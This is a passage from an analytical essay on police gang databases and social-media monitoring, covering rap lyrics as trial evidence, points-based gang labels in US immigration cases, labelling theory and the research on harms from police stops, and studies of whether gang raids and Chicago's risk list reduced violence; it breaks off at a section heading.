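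The usual way to compare such results is an effect size called d:

d = (average rating with the "rap" label − average rating with the "country" label) / typical spread of the ratings

In the second experiment, for example, the averages were 4.69 and 4.20 on a nine-point scale, with a spread of about 1.5, which gives a d of 0.32. For comparisons of three labels, the figure below is an equivalent measure of the labels' overall effect.

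| Experiment | People | Genres compared | Effect on overall rating (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunbar and colleagues, first | 126 | Rap, country | 0.37 |
| Dunbar and colleagues, second | 231 | Rap, country | 0.32 |
| Dunbar and colleagues, third | 314 | Rap, country, none given | 0.31 |

These effects are fairly small. If you picked one person from each group in the first two experiments, the one told the lyrics were rap would give the harsher rating about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

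In the third experiment, people rated lyrics labelled "rap" more harshly than lyrics with no label, while the "country" label made no difference. So the gap between the two labels seems to come from a dislike of rap rather than a fondness for country. The writer's race had no detectable effect.

The experiments were less consistent on the result that matters most in court, which is whether people think the lyrics describe real events. In the first two, people were more likely to think so if they believed the lyrics were rap, but in the third they were not. The evidence that the rap label makes people disapprove is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes them take lyrics literally.

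In *Imagining violent criminals*, Dunbar and Kubrin (2018) asked 548 people to judge a songwriter. Everyone read the same folk lyrics, labelled as rap, country or heavy metal, and some also saw a photograph of a young Black or white man. The genre label had an effect of 0.33 on an overall rating of bad character, and people rated the writer worst when the lyrics were labelled as rap. The label had a larger effect on whether people thought the writer belonged to a gang (0.55), and smaller effects on whether they thought the writer was involved in crime (0.29) or had a criminal record (0.27).

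Race again made no significant difference when people saw a photograph. Among people who saw none, those who imagined a Black songwriter judged him more harshly than those who imagined a white one. This comparison can't separate racial prejudice from prejudice against rap, because 81 percent of the people told the song was rap imagined a Black writer, and 98 percent of those told it was country imagined a white one.

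More recent findings are similar. In *Art Battle*, Akinseye, Alceste and Peters (2026) ran two experiments, with 465 and 349 people. Participants considered rap more criminal and harmful than stand-up comedy, and race had little effect on their judgements.

The experiments don't show how often lyrics change a verdict. Participants read a few lines without hearing witnesses or discussing the case with other jurors. The lyrics were also old and rather tame. In the 2018 study, however, older people and people who never listened to rap reacted more strongly to the label, and both groups may well sit on juries. *Rap as Evidence* (2022), a legal commentary, adds that a judge who decides whether a jury may hear the lyrics could have the same bias.

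### When should a jury hear the lyrics?

Prosecutors argue that lyrics can show motive, intention or knowledge of a crime, and sometimes they do. If a song describes where a killer hid a gun, and police find it there a week later, it would be odd to keep the song from the jury just because it is a song. A song can also be a threat if the writer sends it to the person it names.

Dunbar and Kubrin report that in a 2004 handbook, the prosecutor Alan Jackson recommended using music lyrics to show jurors the "real defendant", whom he described as "a criminal wearing a do-rag and throwing a gang sign". This advice is hard to defend because American courts generally don't let prosecutors argue that a defendant probably committed a crime because he is the kind of person who would.

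McKinley Phipps, a rapper from New Orleans, was on trial over a fatal shooting at a club in 2000. The prosecutor used his stage name, "Mac the Camouflage Assassin", and violent lines from one of his albums to suggest that he could kill. Phipps said the songs were about his father's experience in Vietnam. There was no physical evidence against him and the eyewitnesses were inconsistent, but the jury convicted him of manslaughter and he was sentenced to 30 years. We can't know whether the lyrics decided the case, but they weren't about the shooting, so their main effect was probably to make him look violent.

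California's Assembly Bill 2799, which took effect in January 2023, restricts this use of lyrics. It covers creative expression in general, including music, dance and film. A judge must assume that a work has little value as evidence unless the defendant created it near the time of the crime, it closely resembles the crime, or it contains details that the public didn't know. The judge must also consider whether the work would lead jurors to see the defendant as a violent person or bring racial bias into the trial. The bill cited the 2018 experiment, according to Dunbar's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025).

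The law still allows some lyrics as evidence. The jury would probably still hear the song about the hidden gun, but probably not Phipps's album. This seems like roughly the right distinction, although "closely resembles" gives judges a lot of discretion. Drill songs often describe shootings, so a prosecutor can often find one that resembles the case.

The rules in England and Wales are more favourable to prosecutors. Courts can admit evidence of bad character partly to show that a defendant tends to commit a certain kind of crime, though a judge must exclude it if it would make the trial unfair. There was no special rule for lyrics when the campaign group Art Not Evidence started in 2023, and the group drafted a bill that would let prosecutors use creative works only under stricter conditions. The bill would be a bigger change than California's new law, which mostly reinforces an existing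 rule against judging people by their character.

### Boston's gang database in an asylum case

A person facing deportation has no jury and no right to a lawyer at public expense, and immigration judges can accept evidence that a criminal court would exclude. A gang label can therefore do more harm in immigration court than in criminal court, even if nobody charges the person with a crime.

Cristian Diaz Ortiz came to the United States from El Salvador as a teenager. He asked for asylum because he feared that the gang MS-13 would persecute him for his evangelical Christian faith. In response, the government submitted a file from the Boston Regional Intelligence Center that identified him as a verified member of MS-13. The immigration judge relied on the file, did not believe him and refused asylum.

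Boston's gang database assigned people points, and ten points made someone a "verified" member. Diaz Ortiz had 21, mostly because officers had seen him with other young people they considered gang members. Each such contact was usually worth two points, so a teenager could be verified after being seen with the same classmate five times, even if the police were wrong about the classmate.

In January 2022, in *Diaz Ortiz v. Garland*, the full federal appeals court in Boston set aside the decision against him and sent the case back. It found that the point system was erratic and that the file didn't explain why these contacts showed gang membership. The officers had mostly described a teenager spending time with friends.

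The ruling criticised the quality of this evidence but didn't forbid immigration judges from using gang databases. Although it mainly concerned meetings in the street, the same criticism applies to a list that counts Facebook friends, since an online connection is usually weaker evidence than time spent together.

### The 2025 points guide

In 2025 the US government used a points system to decide whom it could deport as a member of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. That March, President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law from 1798, to remove alleged members without the usual immigration hearings. The agents' scoring guide became public when lawyers for some of the Venezuelans filed it in court.

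Under the guide, a Venezuelan aged 14 or over who wasn't a US citizen or permanent resident counted as a gang member if they scored eight points or more. Six or seven points could be enough if a supervisor and a government lawyer agreed. A social media post displaying the gang's symbols or showing the person with known members was worth two points, as was a hand sign. A tattoo denoting loyalty to the gang was worth four.

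A post alone therefore couldn't classify someone as a member. But a person with a tattoo who posted a picture of himself making a gesture could reach eight points without any evidence of a crime. As a safeguard, the guide told agents to consult a supervisor and a lawyer before deciding cases in which all the points came from symbols and associations. That helps only if the supervisor and lawyer know more about the symbols than the agent does.

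Jerce Reyes Barrios, a former professional footballer, was among the 238 Venezuelans whom the government flew to a prison in El Salvador on 15 March 2025. His lawyer said officials had relied on a tattoo of a football with a crown and a social media picture of him making a hand gesture. She said the tattoo was based on the Real Madrid badge and the gesture meant "I love you" in sign language. The Department of Homeland Security replied that its assessments went beyond a single tattoo, and that his own social media showed he was in the gang.

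The tattoo, the gesture and the post would total exactly eight points if agents counted them all as gang symbols, but it isn't clear how agents actually scored him. The points aren't independent, because an agent who misreads the tattoo is more likely to misread the gesture and the post that shows it.

Reporters from ProPublica, the Texas Tribune and Venezuelan news organisations obtained government data on the 238 men. According to the data, only 32 had been convicted of crimes in the United States, mostly nonviolent ones. For most of the men, then, the case for calling them dangerous depended heavily on the gang label. The data doesn't prove that the men without US convictions weren't gang members, since a gang member can avoid conviction or commit crimes elsewhere.

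In April 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that people facing removal under the act must receive notice and a chance to challenge it in court. The ruling came too late for the men on the March flights. In June, James Boasberg, a federal judge in Washington, found that the government had denied those removed under the act that chance, and cited significant evidence that many had no connection to the gang. El Salvador sent the Venezuelans home in July as part of a prisoner exchange. Neither the rulings nor the exchange established how often the points correctly identified gang members.

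### Can New York keep gang labels from immigration agents?

According to the NYPD's policy on its gang database, police don't share the information for immigration enforcement. In 2013, the city council limited when police could honour a detainer, a request to hold someone for immigration authorities, but made an exception for any "known gang member". A 2014 law dropped that exception. To honour a detainer, police now need a judge's warrant, and the person must have a conviction for a violent or serious crime or be a possible match on a terrorism watch list.

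The New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI Examined Five Incidents and Identified One Where an NYPD Officer Violated* (2025) examines whether police followed such laws. It found that the NYPD's policies complied and that one officer had broken the law. In another incident, police commanders cancelled an operation at two hotels when they learned that federal agents planned to arrest people there for entering the country illegally.

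The officer who broke the law belonged to a federal task force on violent gangs. In November 2024, federal colleagues gave him a list of people who might face immigration enforcement. He set up alerts to email him whenever one of them had contact with the NYPD. The department learned of this from the investigators. It then removed him from the task force and said it had found no evidence that officers had acted on the alerts.

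In March 2025, federal agents asked the NYPD about an earlier arrest of Leqaa Kordia, saying they were investigating money laundering. The police sent information from a sealed record, which they shouldn't have disclosed to anyone, and the government used it in her immigration case. The investigators found that this didn't break the sanctuary laws, because the request was supposedly for a criminal investigation. A ban on sharing information for immigration enforcement therefore depends on federal agents telling the truth about why they want it and not using it for something else later.

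The other case involved Merwil Gutiérrez Flores, a young Venezuelan whom police had arrested in the Bronx for possessing a gun. Local prosecutors declined to charge him, but the FBI said federal prosecutors might. On 25 February 2025 the police handed him over to the FBI, which promptly transferred him to immigration detention. Less than three weeks later he was on one of the planes to El Salvador. The investigators found no violation here either, but they recommended closer checks on all transfers to federal agents, and the NYPD agreed.

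The investigators don't mention the gang database in their summary of the five incidents, so the inquiry provides no evidence that police shared gang labels. It also can't rule out that they did, because the NYPD hadn't kept the complete records of federal requests for help with immigration enforcement that city law requires. The request from the gang task force was missing from its records.

The investigators recommended an audit of emails to officers on federal task forces, and the NYPD accepted this too. An email audit would miss anything an officer passed on in conversation. Any officer can look up a name and see the person's alleged gang, so the department would also need to check which names task force officers searched for and whether any of those people were later held in immigration detention.

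## What does being watched and labelled do to people?

Teenagers whom police stop tend to report feeling more distress and committing more crime afterwards, and young adults with an arrest or conviction are more likely to go without medical care or a bank account. But nearly all of this research is about stops and arrests. Very little of it covers people on police gang lists, many of whom don't know they are listed. A label they don't know about could still hurt them if officers act on it, but not by making them feel ashamed.

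Critics describe four kinds of harm: a changed self-image, more stops and detentions, silence and withdrawal, and avoidance of institutions such as hospitals and schools.

### Labelling theory

Labelling theory holds that officially treating someone as a criminal can lead them to commit more crime. The American sociologists Howard Becker and Edwin Lemert did much to develop it in the 1950s and 1960s. Lemert distinguished a person's first offences, which can have many causes, from "secondary deviance", the later offences that result from other people's reactions to the first ones.

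Suppose a school hears that police consider a 15-year-old a gang member. Teachers may watch him more closely and suspend him sooner, so his grades suffer and he has less to lose. Other parents may keep their children away from him, so he spends more time with friends who are already in trouble. He may also start to see himself as others seem to, and feel less guilty if he breaks the law.

Police who stop a lot of teenagers usually expect the stops to reduce offending. According to deterrence theory, someone who has been caught, or nearly caught, will be more careful next time. Stops could deter some teenagers and make others more likely to offend, so the practical question is which effect is larger on average.

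### What happened to teenagers after police stopped them

Wiley, Slocum and Esbensen (2013), in *Unintended Consequences of Being Stopped or Arrested*, used four rounds of surveys of 2,127 middle-school students in seven American cities. They compared students whom police had stopped or arrested with similar students who had no police contact. The stopped and arrested students later reported more delinquency. Weaker ties to school and other conventional life, a more deviant self-image and more delinquent friends explained part of the difference, as labelling theory predicts.

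Chicago Policy Review's *Stop, Children, What's That Sound?* (2014) reports that students in the study whom police had stopped or arrested expected to feel less guilt about breaking rules, found more ways to justify it and had lower grades. The arrested students differed from those who had been stopped mainly in having more delinquent friends. This difference is surprisingly small, since an arrest is much more serious than a stop.

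Matching students in this way removes only the differences that the researchers measured. If a boy had just started spending time with a rougher crowd, that could explain both why police stopped him and why he got into more trouble afterwards.

*The criminogenic and psychological effects of police stops* (Del Toro, Lloyd and colleagues, 2019) analysed surveys of 645 boys, nearly all of them Black, Latino or multiracial. The boys attended six high schools in heavily policed neighbourhoods of a large southern city and were about 15 at the start. Every six months, up to four times, they reported how often police had stopped them on foot, how distressed they felt, and how often they had committed any of 15 delinquent acts, such as stealing something worth more than $50. Forty percent reported at least one stop over the two years.

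Boys who reported more police stops also reported more delinquency 6, 12 and 18 months later, even after the researchers accounted for earlier delinquency, grades and attitudes to the police. The link was stronger for younger boys, and distress explained a small part of it.

Del Toro and colleagues estimate the effect of each stop at 0.10 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely scores are spread). That is roughly equivalent to half the boys stopped each going on to commit one more kind of offence, one to three times in six months. They give an effect of 0.50 SD for the 78 boys stopped five or more times. This appears to be the first figure multiplied by five, not a separate measurement, so it holds only if a fifth stop does as much harm as the first.

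Many of the boys also missed surveys, and only 158 answered all four. Those who left after the first round had reported more stops and more delinquency than those who stayed. Del Toro and colleagues therefore think their estimate is cautious. They may be right, but nobody knows what happened to the boys who left.

Petersen, Weisburd and colleagues (2023), in *Police stops to reduce crime*, reviewed 40 studies of pedestrian stops and pooled the results:

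| Outcome for people whom police had stopped | Difference from the comparison group |
|---|---|
| Mental health problem | 46 percent higher odds |
| Physical health problem | 36 percent higher odds |
| Attitude to the police | 0.38 SD more negative |
| Self-reported crime or delinquency | 0.30 SD higher |

A gap of 0.30 standard deviations means that if you picked one person whom police had stopped and one whom they hadn't, the stopped person would report committing more crime about 58 percent of the time. The effect on mental health was much larger for young people. However, the studies often couldn't show which came first, so some people may have been unwell or breaking the law before police stopped them. Petersen and colleagues also found that crime fell by 13 percent in areas where police used stops more, so stops can help a neighbourhood and still harm the people stopped.

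None of these teenagers was in a study about gang lists. They knew they had been stopped, and the stop may have been frightening or humiliating. If police label a boy secretly and never act on it, labelling theory gives no reason to expect his self-image to change. The theory applies more directly when the label becomes known. Tyzjay Davis, one of the three men suing New York over its gang database, says he learned of his label in 2019, when a relative saw his picture on a bulletin board of "Harbor Gang" members outside a police precinct.

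In 2023 the NYPD did not tell minors or their parents that the minors had been listed, but its 2026 policy generally requires officers to tell a parent. A parent who knows can object, or can keep a closer eye on a teenager who is in danger. But telling the family also reveals a label that had been secret. It would be worth studying how these teenagers fare after their parents are told.

### Does a label bring more stops?

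A label can affect how police treat people who don't know they have been labelled. An officer in New York who looks up a driver and sees the label might search the driver instead of giving a two-minute warning.

In Chicago, police filled out more contact cards for people on their risk list than for similar people who weren't on it. This comparison is the closest thing to a test, but gang affiliation was only one part of the score behind the list.

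Del Toro and colleagues also found that boys who had already been stopped were likely to report more stops later. Their delinquency didn't clearly predict later stops, which suggests that behaving well didn't protect a boy much. But in the simplest version of the analysis, the link from delinquency to later stops only narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so behaviour may still have made some difference. Repeated stops can also reflect circumstances that don't change, such as living on a heavily patrolled block.

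### Silence online

People sometimes avoid saying things or meeting people, even when doing so is lawful, because they fear being watched or punished. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. It's hard to measure because researchers have to count things that people didn't say.

*Chilling Effects* (2016), by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney, examined Wikipedia traffic before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed how widely American intelligence agencies monitored the internet. Views of 48 articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as car bombs and the Taliban, fell by about a fifth after the leaks, even though reading about such subjects is legal. Articles on less sensitive subjects didn't show the same drop.

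In *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff showed 255 people a made-up Facebook post about American air strikes on Islamic State, and reminded some of them that the government might be monitoring what they did online. The reminder made people less willing to voice an opinion they thought most others would reject. This happened mainly among people who thought such surveillance was justified.

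Both studies support the general idea, but they are about intelligence agencies that watch everybody. A teenager in the Bronx has more reason to worry about a local detective who knows his friends. However, people who think the surveillance is unjustified may not react like the people Stoycheff studied. Some young people also have strong reasons to keep posting, like the Chicago drill rappers who needed an audience. Others may move their conversations to private messages, which police would see as concealment, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that they had stopped talking.

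Contact with the police can also make people speak up. The Society Pages, a sociology site, summarises research by Brianna Remster and Rory Kramer, who found that people the police had stopped were more likely to avoid institutions but also more likely to attend political rallies and contact officials.

Police monitoring can lead people to censor themselves only if they suspect it, and people who wrongly suspect it may delete every photograph of their friends. The number of people on a gang list is therefore a poor guide to how many people the list silences.

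### Avoiding hospitals, banks and schools

Brayne (2014), in *Surveillance and System Avoidance*, used two national surveys of young Americans, with 15,170 and 8,894 people, to test whether those who have had trouble with the law avoid places that keep records. She compared their involvement with institutions that must keep formal records, such as hospitals, banks, employers and schools, and with those that needn't, such as churches and volunteer groups. If they feared being found, they would mainly avoid the first kind, whereas if they were just less inclined to join in with anything, they would avoid both.

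For one of her tests, Brayne matched people who had been arrested, convicted or jailed with similar people who had not:

| | With an arrest, conviction or time in custody | Similar people without |
|---|---|---|
| Went without medical care they needed | 32.1 percent | 28.2 percent |
| Had no bank account | 41.0 percent | 30.1 percent |
| Neither worked nor studied | 15.7 percent | 12.6 percent |
| Did no volunteering | 74.8 percent | 75.3 percent |
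| Took no part in religious groups | 83.7 percent | 81.8 percent |

The first three differences are statistically significant and the last two are not, which is what the theory predicts. Brayne also followed people over time and found that those who went from no contact to an arrest or worse had 48 percent higher odds of starting to go without care they needed.

Some of these people had good reason to be wary. Under Operation Talon, American officials phoned people with outstanding warrants, told them there was a problem with their food stamps or that they were due a bonus, and arrested them when they came to the welfare office. They arrested more than 10,000 people this way between 1997 and 2006.

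But Brayne's surveys didn't ask people why they stayed away from work or medical care, so she couldn't test directly whether fear was the reason. Some people with a record may be out of work because employers often reject them. Exclusion explains the medical findings less well, because doctors can't refuse patients over a criminal record.

For gang lists, the most relevant people in her data are those whom police had stopped but never arrested, since a listed person may not have been charged with anything. Their odds of going without needed medical care were 33 percent higher than those of people with no police contact. If 22 percent of people with no contact go without care, about 27 percent of those stopped would. They were not significantly less likely to have a bank account, or to be in work or education. So the evidence that light police contact keeps people away from institutions is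 reasonable for medical care but weak for banks, work and education.

More recent research has extended the idea to other authorities. Dwyer Emory and Sementilli (2025), in *Surveilling system exposure and parental institutional disengagement*, call the link between criminal justice contact and disengagement from institutions well established, and ask whether parents also withdraw after dealing with child protection or child support agencies. *Spatial and temporal contexts of formal social control and system involvement* (2025), an article about immigration policing and Latinos in the United States, argues that the threat people respond to varies with place and time. That seems true of gang labels too, since a Venezuelan in New York had much more to fear from one in March 2025 than in 2022.

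People also worry about who can see the label. The NYPD told the city's inspector general that no outside agency had access to its gang database or had received records from it. The men suing the city allege that police share gang labels with prosecutors, the city's education and correction departments, the FBI and immigration authorities. Even if the police are right, a family that believes the allegation may keep a sick teenager away from a clinic.

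### Did the inspector general find that the list is harmless?

In April 2023 the inspector general, part of the New York City Department of Investigation, reported finding no evidence that being in the database had harmed anyone. The inspectors mostly hadn't been able to look for harm in the right places, although people often quote the finding as if they had.

They gave three possible explanations. The first was that the list is harmless. The second was that the NYPD also keeps gang labels elsewhere, such as in precinct files, so an officer who treats someone badly because of a label may not have got it from the database. The third was that police didn't tell people they were listed, so those people could hardly complain. The Legal Aid Society had filed about 550 requests to find out whether its clients were listed, and the police had refused about 98 percent of them. The police began to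 answer more openly in late 2022.

The inspectors also heard about three people who believed the list had hurt them, and confirmed that police had listed all three. One spent more than 18 months in jail after a mass arrest before the more serious charges were dropped and the case ended with a guilty plea to a marijuana charge. Another felt that prosecutors had pressed for gang intelligence in return for a plea deal. The third described bad encounters with officers. Prosecutors told the inspectors that being listed doesn't affect charges or plea negotiations. The inspectors did not determine who was right in any of the three cases.

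The argument about precinct files is correct, and it helps in judging whether shutting the database would work, because officers might go on using the other files. But it matters much less to whether calling someone a gang member does harm. If police hold a man for five hours over jaywalking because of that label, he is harmed whichever system it came from.

The inspectors described fear of being listed as pervasive in New York and said it had reduced confidence in the police, which is a harm even though they didn't count it as one. They based this on discussions with advocacy groups, which hear from the most worried people, so their account is not a good guide to how common the fear is. Petersen and colleagues found little sign that heavy use of stops changes how whole communities see the police, as opposed to how the people stopped see them.

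S.T.O.P. (2023), a New York privacy group, criticized the finding, calling it "preposterous" to suggest that the database might be harmless when 99 percent of the people in it are Black or Latino. That figure shows who would suffer if the list does harm, but not whether it does. Patel and Dyson make a better criticism in *The NYPD's Inspector General has lost its potency*. They write that the inspector general never seriously examined what happens to people with the label, and that the police then claimed the report had cleared the list of causing harm. They also say the office had shrunk from 38 staff in 2017 to about 20. Both work for the Brennan Center, which campaigns against this kind of monitoring, but the inspectors' own report supports their main point.

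### What the three men say

The lawsuit contains the most detailed public accounts of life on the list, though they remain allegations. Judge Cogan set them out in his December 2025 ruling.

Devone Rice says police repeatedly stop him for trivial things, including spitting into a rubbish bin, and question him about unrelated matters. Officers he has never met greet him by name and call him a gang member. He says he now avoids driving, goes out less with his children and has distanced himself from family and friends. Rice, a musician, has also stopped writing songs on subjects that police might associate with gangs. An officer had told one of his collaborators that Rice was in a gang.

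Davis says he moved to North Carolina after his relative saw the precinct's bulletin board, and came back in 2023 when his father died. In June 2024 he took his newborn daughter to a neighbourhood "Family Day", noticed a patrol car circling and decided to leave. Officers pulled him over, arrested him, took the car, and left the baby and her mother on the pavement. He says he now stays at home as much as he can and avoids people from the neighbourhood, because being seen with them might put him back on the active list.

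Quamari McAllister describes two stops in 2017. After the second, police held him for 12 hours over a pocketknife, and the charge was later dismissed. He says he visits his grandfather in the Gowanus Houses, where he grew up, only in daylight and only with his car.

If these accounts are accurate, Rice and Davis have experienced at least two of the four harms, and the song-writing is a clear example of a chilling effect. It is less clear that the database caused the stops. Police ticketed Davis at least twice for driving without a valid licence, so an officer who recognised him may have had another reason to pull him over. Cogan doubted that McAllister was stopped twice because he was listed. But he thought it "entirely conceivable" that other people are suffering similar harms without knowing the cause, and the inspector general made much the same point.

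### How to find out

The inspector general said that settling the question would mean following listed people over time, recording what happens to their jobs, housing and schooling, and separating the effect of the label from that of things like earlier convictions. This separation is difficult because police list people they already suspect, and would probably stop them more often than their neighbours even without a list.

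A software error may have made it easier to test whether the label leads to more stops. The error hid thousands of entries from reviewers until September 2025, and some of the 3,478 people whom police then removed must have qualified for removal years earlier. Researchers could compare them with people whom police removed on time and who had similar records when their reviews fell due. If the label does lead to more stops, the people removed late should have been stopped more often during the extra years, and the gap should have closed after September 2025. This comparison works only if the error affected entries more or less at random, which the department could check.

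An experiment would be more convincing. For a year, the NYPD could hide the gang label from patrol officers' name searches for a randomly chosen half of the 8,563 people listed in October 2025, while detectives kept full access. If police stopped 20 percent of the people with a visible label for something minor that year, a study of this size would probably detect a drop to about 17.5 percent among those whose label was hidden. Researchers should also compare how long police held people in each group. The NYPD would object that officers need the label for their own safety, but leaving warrants and weapons arrests visible could partly address that.

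If the experiment found no difference, the label might be harmless, or officers might be getting the label from precinct files. Records of which files they opened would help show which explanation is right.

Stop records can't reveal shame, silence or a missed doctor's appointment. For those, researchers would have to interview young people from the same neighbourhoods, some of them listed and some not, and ask whether they believe police have listed them. With their consent, the researchers could check the answers against the database afterwards:

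| | Believes police have listed them | Doesn't believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Listed | Affected by the fear and by how police treat them | Affected only by how police treat them |
| Not listed | Affected only by the fear | Affected by neither |

If young people who wrongly believe they are listed avoid clinics and delete their posts as much as those who are listed, then fear causes most of that harm, and telling young people whether they are listed would help many of them. The interviewers shouldn't know who is listed, so that they can't reveal it or let it influence their questions.

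## Does monitoring social media prevent violence?

Monitoring has probably prevented some shootings, but nobody has measured how many. The closest research tested gang raids, a list of people at high risk and a school programme. Social media was only one of several methods behind the raids, and the risk list didn't use it at all. The school programme relied on posts, but it also gave students help that could have worked without the monitoring.

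### The case for watching

In May 2017, New York officers who were monitoring gang members' accounts found a live Facebook video of three men in a car with a gun. Police Magazine (2017) reported that, according to police, the men planned to shoot members of a rival crew, and officers caught them outside a Brooklyn courthouse. If the police account is right, the monitoring may have saved lives, because officers might not have seen the video in time otherwise.

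Other disputes have ended in a killing. Abt, Magori and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing The Role of Social Media in Catalyzing Community Gun Violence*, describe a case in Jacksonville, Florida, where Hakeem "Ksoo" Robinson shot Charles McCormick dead over a song that insulted Robinson's dead brother. Posts that lead to violence generally involve disrespect to someone or a person they love, or a romantic conflict. Tagging, comments and live-streaming add to the risk. But, as Stuart found in Chicago, most online challenges don't lead to violence.

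The people most at risk of being shot tend to come from the same neighbourhoods as the people police watch. The criminologist Anthony Braga (2026), in *Gang Databases Are Crucial to Shooting Reduction Efforts*, points out that 67 percent of New York's shooting victims in 2024 were Black and 29 percent Hispanic, while the figures for suspects were 65 and 33 percent. These figures make the racial makeup of the gang database less surprising, though they don't show that the people on it had anything to do with the shootings. Because most victims are Black or Hispanic, these groups would suffer most if police became worse at preventing shootings.

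The NYPD (2023) told city officials that its gang database helps it "interrupt cycles of violence and prevent acts of violent retaliation". It said about 52 percent of the city's shootings in 2021 and 45 percent in 2022 were gang-related. In a later statement, quoted by Smart Cities Dive, the department said the key was "accurate, immediate intelligence regarding gang membership, location, and rivalries".

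Those percentages measure the size of the problem, not how much the database reduces it. They may also depend partly on the labels, if officers call a shooting gang-related because the victim is on the list.

Police also point to the fall in shootings. New York had a record low of 688 shooting incidents in 2025, and the NYPD (2026) reported another record low for the first five months of 2026. But the gang database shrank by almost half between 2022 and late 2025. Most of the deleted entries were out of date, so the database may still be useful, but police evidently didn't need all those names to reach a record low.

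In January 2026 the NYPD agreed to publish how many people it adds to, renews on and removes from its list each year, but these figures won't show whether the list prevents shootings.

Police sometimes cite solved cases as evidence that monitoring social media prevents violence. WHYY's *Philly police monitoring social media in effort to prevent retaliatory shootings* describes how Philadelphia police identified suspects from public photographs and used warrants to get their private Instagram messages, some of which contained admissions of guilt. This helped solve shootings that had already happened. Arresting a man who has shot at people several times may well prevent another shooting, but the number of arrests doesn't measure how many shootings were prevented.

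Braga also argues that without the database, police might stop more innocent young people. After the murder of Carol Stuart in Boston in 1989, police who did not know who was responsible stopped young Black men indiscriminately. Braga also cites an experiment with fictitious job applicants. When employers could no longer ask about criminal records, the gap in callbacks between white and Black applicants grew from 7 to 43 percent, presumably because some employers used race to guess who had a record.

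This is a serious argument, although Braga knows of no research that has tested it on gang databases. The argument depends on the list being accurate. About two-thirds of the new entries that inspectors sampled in New York were based on social media posts alone, and if officers misread many of those posts, the list will lead them to the wrong people.

### What happened after gang raids

The best evidence for New York's approach comes from gang raids, in which police arrest many alleged members of a gang at once. *How a focused approach to policing made New York safer* (Chalfin, 2022) summarises a 2021 study of these raids by Chalfin, Michael LaForest and Jacob Kaplan. They examined 73 public housing communities that had at least one raid and measured crime in the weeks and months afterwards.

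Shootings and homicides fell by about a third. The effect lasted at least 18 months and then faded. Robberies and thefts did not fall by a similar amount, which makes sense because gangs commit a larger share of shootings than of other crimes. According to Braga, there was also no sign that much of the violence had moved elsewhere.

Police may raid a gang when a feud is at its worst, so shootings might have fallen even without the raid. Chalfin and colleagues found that recent crime trends in communities about to be raided were similar to those in other large public housing communities. This makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

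The researchers estimate that raids explain about a quarter of the fall in shootings in and around public housing between 2011 and 2018, and more than a tenth of the fall across the city. Low-level arrests, such as those for drug possession, didn't rise after the raids and may have fallen. This is good evidence that raids reduced gun violence for a while without a general increase in arrests.

Police raids, including the Harlem arrests of 2014, took many dangerous people off the streets, but they aren't evidence that monitoring social media prevented violence, because police had usually built the cases using several methods. In one investigation of a West Harlem gang, they spent nearly three years using wiretaps, covert cameras, undercover drug purchases and social media before prosecutors charged 48 people in 2021. To isolate the effect of monitoring social media, researchers would have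 to compare this raid with a similar one in which police hadn't used it.

The posts may have identified the gunmen, in which case the raid might have failed without them. Or police may have already known who the gunmen were, and the posts mostly helped prosecutors charge the gunmen's friends. In that case, police could have prevented nearly as many shootings with fewer arrests.

The study can't distinguish between these possibilities, but the difference matters to the people arrested. Chalfin accepts that raids can include people with weak gang ties or none, and that nobody knows how the arrests affect people in the long run. The Marshall Project's *Why New York's 'Precision Policing' Raises Civil Rights Concerns* (2026) reports similar warnings that some of the department's tactics aren't precise.

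Baltimore has had even larger reductions in violence with a different approach, called focused deterrence. Police and their partners identify members of violent groups, warn them that more shootings will bring prosecution, and offer them help. *Reducing Gun Violence at Scale* (Kapustin, Chalfin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the city's homicide rate fell by roughly 60 percent between 2022 and 2025. Homicide also fell in other cities, but Baltimore's rate was about 25 percent below that of a comparison built from several other large cities.

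Braga, who also worked on the Baltimore study, argues that focused deterrence requires police to know who belongs to which gang. That seems right, but police can learn this from outreach workers, witnesses or past shootings as well as from Instagram. Kapustin and colleagues found that no single mechanism explained most of the decline, so we can't tell from the Baltimore study how much social media posts contributed.

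### Chicago's risk list

The first version of Chicago's risk list, the Strategic Subject List, came out in March 2013 with 426 people on it. It didn't use social media. It scored people by how many times they had been arrested with someone who was later killed, or with someone who had been arrested with a later victim. The model counted these links over five years and gave more weight to recent ones.

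*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), a RAND evaluation of the list, found no significant difference between listed people and similar unlisted people in how many were shot or killed over the following year. The study was too small to show that the list had no effect, though it is often read that way. Listed people's odds of being shot were about 20 percent lower, but a rough calculation from the published figures gives a plausible range from 63 percent lower to 75 percent higher, so the list could have helped or harmed quite a lot without the researchers detecting it.

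Homicides across the city fell after police introduced the list, but they had already been falling. The researchers found similar drops when they assumed the list had started in one of the six months before it did.

The one clear difference was that listed people were almost three times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. Only nine listed people were arrested for one, and the plausible range is 1.2 to 6.7 times as likely. Police told the researchers that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. We can't tell from the arrests whether this helped officers catch the right people or drew suspicion to people because they were listed.

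The list identified only three of the city's 405 homicide victims in the following year, and police had no real plan for helping the people it named. Commanders got little guidance. Researchers observed 48 presentations at police management meetings, and more than two-thirds didn't mention the list. Most districts simply told officers to make contact with the people on it.

The Chicago Police Department's *CPD Welcomes the Opportunity to Comment on Recently Published RAND Review* (2016) objected that RAND had tested only the first few months of an early version of the department's predictive risk model, and said the fifth version was more than three times as accurate. The objection was fair at the time, but the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that neither the police nor RAND had evaluated versions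 two to five. The police ended the programme in November 2019.

The inspector general also found that police had left the scores unchanged for almost two and a half years. Anyone arrested in the previous four years, even for a minor offence, got a score, while a person who had been shot but never arrested got none. Richardson and colleagues may therefore have counted only some kinds of arrest when they reported that many listed people had never been arrested.

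Some police also mistook the score, which was meant to find people at risk of being shot, for a gang label. One commander estimated that about 95 percent of the people with scores were gang members or associates, and another officer thought all of them were gang members. Only 16.3 percent were listed in police records as confirmed members.

### Using posts to find students in danger

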